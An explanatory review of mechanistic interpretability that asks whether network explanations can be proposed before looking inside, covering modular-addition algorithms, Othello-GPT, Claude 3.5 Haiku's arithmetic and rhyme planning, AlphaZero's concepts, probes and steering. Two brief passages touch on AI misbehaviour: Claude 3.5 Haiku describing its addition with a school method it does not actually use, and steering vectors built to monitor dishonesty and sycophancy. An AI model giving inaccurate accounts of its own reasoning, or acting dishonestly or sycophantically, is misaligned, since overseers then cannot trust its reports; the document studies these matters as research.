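Ignoring the one in a hundred is called the base-rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are aware of the problem and refer to Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of the argument, which avoids the fallacy by using the success rate of theories across a whole field. To use this version in interpretability, researchers would need to know how often their proposed explanations succeed, and how often wrong ones succeed.

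Researchers have found small networks for which several incompatible explanations pass the same tests, so an explanation that passes may still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that each network has a unique ur-explanation, but the no-miracles reasoning does not rule out two good explanations at different levels of detail. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that there is no single correct way to divide up a network, just as biologists can study an animal's organs or its cells without either being the "real" mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that the statistical tests researchers use may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

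Even if both steps worked, they wouldn't show that the model has to come first, because the second step tests only whether an explanation predicts the activations. That test applies just as well to an explanation someone wrote before the network existed.

### Must the explanation come from the model, or only pass a test there?

The numbered argument establishes that nobody should trust an explanation until they have checked it against the model, but not the stronger conclusion that nobody can even propose the right explanation in advance. Even if a network's variables *need not* match familiar concepts, they still might, and then someone could guess them.

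Sharkey and colleagues come closest to the strong conclusion. They call reverse engineering necessary because networks may use concepts and mechanisms that nobody has thought of. If a network does use them, the strong conclusion is trivially true for that network, since nobody can propose an idea they don't have. But the conclusion doesn't follow for networks in general, and only experience can show how common such networks are.

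The main objection to the strong conclusion comes from the philosophy of science. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, where a scientist thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, where scientists test it. August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether an explanation of a network came from a textbook or from months of studying activations, as long as it passes the same tests.

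Some philosophers think an explanation's origins matter a little, and their view favours explanations specified in advance. As Pizzochero and Ratti explain, predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if nobody used it to build the theory. General relativity gained a great deal of credit when astronomers observed starlight bending around the Sun. It would have gained less if Einstein had adjusted the theory to produce a known amount of bending. Similarly, if a researcher writes down an algorithm before opening a network and then finds its intermediate values in the activations, the algorithm has predicted those activations. An algorithm pieced together from the same activations would only have accommodated them. A model-first researcher can earn the same credit, but only by testing the explanation on inputs and interventions that played no part in building it.

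Hewitt and colleagues worry about confirmation bias, because someone who starts with a favourite concept may accept a loose match too easily. That is a good reason to make the tests harder, but not to ban hypotheses because of where they came from.

Model-first researchers reply more convincingly that there are far too many algorithms to test. If an algorithm has ten steps and each step could be any of twenty operations, there are $20^{10}$ combinations, or about ten trillion. Most won't do the task, but researchers have no systematic way to choose which of the rest to test. Sun and Toneva knew that the right procedure was among their six because they had generated their networks from those six. With an ordinary trained network, nobody knows whether the right algorithm is on the list. If it isn't, a careful test will reject every candidate and leave the researcher without an explanation,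 while a careless test may accept the closest one.

Researchers can still use a system's behaviour to propose and rule out algorithms, as Williams and colleagues note neuroscientists do. They recommend studying odd cases and patterns of failure that are typical of particular algorithms, as well as overall accuracy. A single test with $n = -4$, for instance, is enough to tell the summing loop from the formula without looking inside. Williams and colleagues also mention philosophers who have tried to write down the strategies that scientists use to discover mechanisms. These approaches can make the list of candidate algorithms much shorter, though they don't guarantee that it will include the right one.

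Reverse engineers also have to guess, because they must propose a role for each part before they can test it. Activations narrow down the hypotheses, just as behaviour and knowledge of the task do. So the reply supports the claim that, for many networks, looking inside first will find the right explanation sooner than working through a list of hypotheses, but it doesn't support the strong conclusion.

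### What if networks converge on our concepts?

If capable networks ended up with human concepts, concepts chosen in advance would be good guesses and the search would be much easier. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this idea. It proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption record the same scene, so a network that models photographs well and one that models text well should come to represent the world in similar ways. The paper gives three reasons to expect this. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

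A related idea is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that the structure of the world leads many kinds of learner to the same high-level concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class both ideas as forms of "universality of learned concepts". If some form of universality is true, they expect the problem of unshared concepts to shrink as networks grow, though they don't know how large they would have to be.

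To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues compared which items different networks represent as similar. For each item, they listed its nearest neighbours in each of two networks and calculated the fraction that the lists shared. The pair's score is the average of these fractions. If a photograph of a beach has ten nearest neighbours in each network and four are the same, its fraction is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks were more similar to each other than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the images. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks' representations resembled brain activity and visual similarity measured from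 networks agreed with people's judgements.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Wider networks produce longer lists of activations, and on several common measures, longer lists look more alike even if they are unrelated. Deeper networks can also look more alike than they are. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a close match by luck.

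To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above the chance level. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this greatly changed the results for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. For one of these, linear CKA, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their nearest neighbours increasingly matched those in the vision models, but the distances between items did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

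In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic about large-scale structure. The local measure that held up compares *which* items are related, while the global measures that did badly also depend on *how far apart* they are. So they built a global measure that ignores distance. For each network, they linked all the items into the tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This overlap also tended to grow with ability, even after the same correction for chance. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, the trend faded at both the local and global scales.

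How much networks converge therefore depends on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that with a loose enough standard and a small enough sample, almost any two networks will seem to match. If distances have to match exactly, representations from networks of different sizes generally can't count as the same. The choice of data also matters. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

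For someone choosing concepts in advance, the surviving evidence is mildly encouraging. If networks and people both treat beaches as similar to each other, it is reasonable to look for the concept "beach" in a network. But most of the evidence compares networks with each other, and networks might share concepts that people lack. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures don't establish what those structures represent. Agreement about which things are similar also doesn't show what a network does with them, so it gives little help in working out which algorithm the network uses.

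Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow. They argue that networks that surpass us will do so by using things we don't yet understand, even if the gap may have seemed to close while networks were catching up with people. This is plausible for Go and protein folding, but it doesn't follow for everything a network does. A network can be far better than people at chess and still keep track of whether the king is safe, and researchers have found traces of the concept of king safety in chess programs.

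### Concepts that nobody could grasp

If a network's concepts went far enough beyond ours, starting with the model wouldn't help either. Some of the concepts that a machine uses and people don't understand may just be unfamiliar, and people could learn them from a good explanation. Others might be impossible to translate into human terms, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts". If a network relied heavily on alien concepts, a researcher could find the right variable, measure it and intervene on it, and still not understand it.

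They hope this doesn't happen, and state that hope as a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version is that people can understand most of what is important. They compare this to how any universal computer can run any other computer's programs, however slowly. Perhaps some minds are universal in a similar way, and can understand any other mind in the same "explanatory complexity class".

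Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave both the proof and a definition of "explanatory complexity class" to others. They say it would roughly require explanations that people can read and whose length grows more slowly than the number of weights. The Alignment Research Center, by contrast, expects explanations about as large as the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if even the weak version is false, mechanistic interpretability researchers should consider working on something else.

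To work with concepts that are merely unfamiliar, Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words, or neologisms, that both people and machines could use. They gave a language model a new word with its own list of numbers, then adjusted that list using examples of preferred responses while leaving the model's weights alone. One new word let them control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. A third stood for what the model rated as a good response, and using it in prompts let them see what kinds of response those were. They acknowledge that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and suggest starting with concepts just beyond what people already know.

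In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters, all of them world champions in some form of the game. This shows that people can learn at least some of a superhuman network's concepts by starting from the network. It is weak evidence for Explanatory Optimism, though, because the researchers looked for teachable concepts and would have filtered out a truly alien one before any grandmaster saw it.

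## What have researchers found that they did not expect?

Researchers have to study networks to find out how often people's guesses about how they work are wrong. They have reported surprising cases in networks ranging from a one-layer transformer that does arithmetic to a commercial language model and a superhuman chess program. In four of the best-known cases, the obvious explanation was wrong or left out something important.

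### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers add two numbers modulo 113 quite differently from most people, who would add them as usual and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. They don't report having expected the usual method, but they call the first sign of the transformers' method "surprising".

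Nanda and colleagues' main transformer had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got all of these right but did badly on the remaining pairs until, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking", and Nanda and colleagues analysed the network's internal computations to explain it.

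They started with the embedding, the table that gives each number from 0 to 112 its first list of activations. These activations rise and fall in waves as the numbers increase. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strongly present. Later parts of the network used five of them significantly.

A wave of frequency $k$ gives the number $a$ two coordinates, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is 113. These coordinates place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so adding $b$ means turning through a further angle. The network combines the two angles with an identity from school trigonometry,

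$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and a similar one for the sine. Its last step gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

and adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

If $c$ is the right answer, then $a+b-c$ is either 0 or $p$, so the angle is either zero or $k$ full turns, and its cosine is 1, the largest value a cosine can have. If $c$ is any other number from 0 to $p-1$, then $a+b-c$ isn't a multiple of $p$. Because $p$ is prime and $k$ is smaller than $p$, $k(a+b-c)$ isn't a multiple of $p$ either, so the angle is not a whole number of turns and its cosine is less than 1.

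For example, take $p = 5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. For $c = 2$ and $k = 1$, the score is $\cos(2\pi \times 5/5) = \cos(2\pi) = 1$. The other answers score less:

| $c$ | $a+b-c$ | Score for $k=1$ | Score for $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **5** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
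| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The second frequency helps because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. This help matters much more with $p = 113$, since two wrong answers score about 0.998 at any single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that it matched several of the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error, but keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

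### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a network's design is enough to make it learn a different algorithm for modular addition. This is surprising because rotation around a circle, once pointed out, seems such a natural method that one might expect every network to use it. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. Another, whose attention they fixed so that it always gave equal weight to every token, used a method they call Pizza.

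Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it then finds the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the inputs, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute.

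The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor doesn't depend on $c$, so the right answer normally still has the highest score, but its lead is smaller when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For example, $1+1$, $3+4$ and $0+2$ all equal 2 modulo 5. With $k = 1$, Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three sums, while Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31.

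Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the fixed-attention network. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle compensates for the others' weaknesses.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between fixed and standard. As they allowed more standard attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. Some networks seemed to use both. But only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had embeddings that formed nearly perfect circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Clock and Pizza may therefore not be the most common solutions, although they are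 the best understood because Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular algorithms for future study.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one circle. Different frequencies put the numbers in different orders around their circles, so the groups differ, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups whose neurons are active.

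McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments matched this prediction. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a network of connections in the same order but store their lists differently.

Given that comparison, the disagreement with Zhong and colleagues seems to be mostly about levels of description. Clock and Pizza compute different intermediate values, so a step-by-step explanation of Clock is wrong about a Pizza network. The more abstract account is right about both but gives less detail. Someone writing an explanation in advance would be more likely to be right with the abstract account, but McCracken and colleagues arrived at it only after other researchers had spent two years examining trained networks.

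### Whose disc is it?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. The network's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Even when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain its success.

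Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the network kept track of the board. They trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty, which is how anyone watching a game would describe it. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, only a little better than the rate of about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were themselves small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. When the researchers changed the activations until a nonlinear probe read a different board, the network's moves changed to fit that board. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

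The linear probes' errors were almost entirely about colour. About 53% of squares in the data were empty. Identifying every empty square correctly and guessing colours at random for the rest would give an error rate of about 23.5%, close to that of the linear probes.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding the explanation by studying individual neurons. One neuron seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Because the players alternate, in both cases the opponent had D1 and the player about to move had E2. The network was representing discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

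Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". These probes got as few as 0.4% of squares wrong, fewer than the nonlinear probes for black and white. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. The two papers' figures for the same kind of probe differ somewhat.

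| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The choice of words mattered so much because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black if $m$ and $t$ are equal and white if they differ. A linear probe that reads $m$ and $t$ computes $um + vt + b$, with fixed $u$, $v$ and $b$, and the result must be positive for black and negative for white. The results for the two black cases are $u + v + b$ and $-u - v + b$, which add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The results for the two white cases also add up to $2b$, so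 $b$ must be negative. No values of $u$, $v$ and $b$ satisfy both requirements, even though the activations contain everything needed to work out the colour.

The linear directions also made the network simpler to control. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear method.

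The new explanation was still incomplete. If the network always computed the board state before predicting a move, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often readable first, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are left, the network can find legal moves by a simpler route. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network probably uses both the board representation and the simpler route.

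Researchers could have thought of labelling discs "mine" and "yours" without looking inside the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, so they stay the same if we swap the colour of every disc and also swap whose turn it is. Li and colleagues had a good hypothesis about what the network represented, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found similar board features in seven different language models. But Li and colleagues made the mistake of describing each disc by its colour, as a spectator would, rather than by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

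### Mental arithmetic and planned rhymes

Researchers trained each of the networks above to do a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the MLP neurons, and traced which features influence which others on a given prompt. Because the replacement doesn't match the original exactly, they treated these traces as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the original model.

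Researchers asked a language model for the sum of 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes two natural guesses about how the model might do this. It might have memorised the answer, or it might use the method taught at school, adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think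 the model learned to describe addition from explanations that people had written, but learned to do it by a separate process.

The school method is partly right as an explanation. Children memorise that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and the model seems to use a table of such facts, but Lindsey and colleagues did not find the carrying step. They found the same "6 plus 9" feature in text with no obvious connection to addition, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There, the feature helps to predict the year 1995 from the volume number and the year the journal began. When they replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the last digit of the predicted year changed from 5 to 8.

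The researchers gave the model a first line of poetry ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They expected it to improvise until the last word and then pick one that both rhymed and made sense. According to Anthropic, they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, but they found that it did.

Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. These features affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". The same change had no effect at any other token they tried. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

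Lindsey and colleagues found good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but not that it always does. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features. More generally, they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published cases as a biased sample that covers only a small part of what the model does.

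### Chess concepts that didn't come from people

People usually explain a chess program using concepts like king safety and control of the centre. These concepts work up to a point even for AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. An earlier study, which Nanda and colleagues cite in their work on modular addition, found that AlphaZero quickly learned many human chess concepts during training.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, found the new concepts that they taught to four grandmasters without choosing any of them beforehand. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the researchers compared its activations along the best continuation with those along a worse one. They then searched for a direction $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

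$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. A direction like this may represent something that AlphaZero's good moves have in common.

Most of the directions were not useful, so the researchers filtered them. First, they tested whether each could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet choose the same moves, trained it on positions that strongly expressed the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

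In the final test, the grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four improved. This suggests that the concepts are about chess and not just quirks of the network, although four players are too few to say how large the effect is. The improvement also doesn't show that the grandmasters understood each concept the way AlphaZero uses it, because they could have learned to find good moves in similar positions without being able to say what those positions had in common.

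Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a discovery that nobody could have written down in advance. According to the published paper's summary of its significance, reproduced by Bownds (2025) in *An example of AI representing concepts outside the current sphere*, the researchers found the knowledge "without a priori knowing what it is or where to start". But they did assume what form a concept would take, since they searched only for sparse directions that separate better play from worse.

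Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs that another strong chess network also moves away from human concepts. They studied a 270-million-weight transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers, whose representations they describe as alien. Othello-GPT gives reason for caution about this conclusion. A familiar concept was hard to read there too, because the network used a slightly different concept that any player would understand.

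### Could anyone have guessed?

Zhong and colleagues' result is the most damaging to the hope of explaining a network from its task alone. Their transformers all learned the same task from the same data and gave the right answers, but some used the Clock algorithm and others used Pizza. A step-by-step explanation based only on the task and the data can't be right about both groups. It would also have to account for how the architecture affects which algorithm a network learns. Even that might not be enough, because Zhong and colleagues report that changing the random starting weights can also lead to a different algorithm.

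The other cases are less general. In each, a sensible guess about one network was wrong or incomplete, but we can't infer from them how often sensible guesses fail. People remember these cases because they were surprising, and a paper reporting that a network does what everyone assumed would attract less attention. Some results were expected, including one in the paper that reported the planned rhymes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin, the two steps most people would take. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps, so the two-step explanation was right but incomplete.

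Some of the unexpected explanations were available beforehand but weren't anyone's first choice. Lindsey and colleagues had considered both improvisation and planning as ways a model might write a rhyme. They expected improvisation and found planning, but someone who tested both would have found the answer without any new ideas. Labelling Othello pieces "mine" and "yours" follows from the rules of the game. The trigonometry in the Clock algorithm is centuries old, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise it in the weights because they already knew it. The Pizza algorithm is a better example of a new idea, since nobody seems to have described it before Zhong and colleagues found it in a network, though it uses only school mathematics.

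Researchers can miss an algorithm if they analyse a network with the wrong mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies transformers that learn to multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had analysed these networks with the Fourier transform that worked for addition and found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. The paper instead uses a version of the transform that mathematicians designed long ago for multiplication, and with it only a few frequencies stand out.

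The network turns multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: $1 = 2^0$, $2 = 2^1$, $4 = 2^2$ and $3 = 2^3$. To multiply 3 by 4, we can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents repeat every four steps, so 5 counts as 1, and the answer is $2^1 = 2$. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The researchers who missed this could examine the network but lacked the right piece of existing mathematics, so the case supports knowing the subject as much as it supports looking inside the network.

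A surprising finding can also become a later researcher's starting hypothesis. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies an image-generating network that receives pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum. It tests for the waves and trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues had found, and finds both. Researchers had to examine a network's internals in 2023 to discover that it adds by rotation, but by 2026 a researcher could have written that explanation down before training began. Theorists had also derived similar solutions for simplified networks by then.

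A fairer way to measure how often networks surprise researchers would be to collect predictions before anyone looks inside, then count how many were right. Something like this happened by chance with Othello-GPT. Nanda reports that, before he published his result, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probes were reading a simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Olah was right, but he had predicted only the form of the representation. He had not predicted that the variable would be "mine" and "yours", which Nanda found by following a neuron.

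## How do concept-first methods work, and when do they explain anything?

Concept-first methods start from a human concept and look for it in the network, so they risk looking for the wrong one. Li and colleagues, for example, probed Othello-GPT for "black" and "white" discs when the network represented them as "mine" and "yours". If researchers do find the concept, how much that explains depends on the test. A probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, while steering shows that changing a direction in the activations changes the output. An interchange intervention tests whether part of the network plays the same role as a variable in an algorithm. Researchers can also build an explanation into a network from the start, which leaves less to discover.

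### Reading a concept from the activations

A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$ at one layer, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. Activations further along the direction $w$ get higher scores.

Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues called such a direction a concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To get one for "striped", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate an image network's activations for striped things from its activations for random images. The researcher can then calculate, for each zebra photograph, whether moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. If the score would rise for most of the photographs, it is sensitive to that direction.

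Barez and colleagues recount that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of information that activations contain. But a probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label.

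| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-neuron probe's 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because the same probe does nearly as well on a random version of its task. In another task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

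*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. The comparison is still a good warning about how much a probe can memorise, even if the difference in accuracy isn't a clean measure of what the network encodes about grammar.

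### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

There is less reason to expect human concepts in AlphaZero than in a network trained on human text, because AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed it for many concepts, defining each as a function that gives a number for any chess position. Some were simple, such as whether the player has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written formula for judging positions.

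For most concepts, the researchers trained linear probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and the researchers penalised the probes for using many of them. They measured success by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall score, $r^2$ after ten layers was very low early in AlphaZero's training but above 0.75 by 64,000 steps. Since the researchers trained every probe in the same way, the improvement must have come from changes in AlphaZero.

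Some probes failed, particularly those for pawn concepts, and a few had an $r^2$ near zero at every layer. A low score is hard to interpret, because AlphaZero might not compute the concept or might store it in a form that the probe can't read. A concept like "threats" also depends on how serious each threat is, which AlphaZero might evaluate differently from Stockfish. Probes for more specific threats, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen, did well.

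McGrath and colleagues also learned something from the probes' mistakes about how AlphaZero's network differs from the human concepts they were searching for. They looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture like this because its search plays out the exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network itself seems to do some of this looking ahead.

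None of this shows that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the concept. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network to prove that a probe can find information that plays no part in the output. For example, if a network copies an input to a neuron and later layers multiply that neuron's value by zero, a probe can read the input perfectly from the neuron even though the neuron has no effect on the output.

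### Steering along a chosen direction

To test whether a direction matters, researchers can change the activations along it. In steering, they replace the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction for some concept and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

Andy Zou and colleagues turned this into a general approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They gave language models pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the direction that best accounted for the differences in activations. They could then use this direction to watch for dishonesty, or add it to the activations to make the model more honest.

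*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, automates most of the work of finding a vector for a trait. The researcher supplies the trait's name, such as "sycophancy", and a short description. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions that might bring it out. The persona vector is the average activation over responses that show the trait, minus the average over responses that don't. Adding this vector to a model's activations made the model show more of the trait. When Chen and colleagues trained models further on new data, the models whose activations moved further along the vector also tended to show more of the trait.

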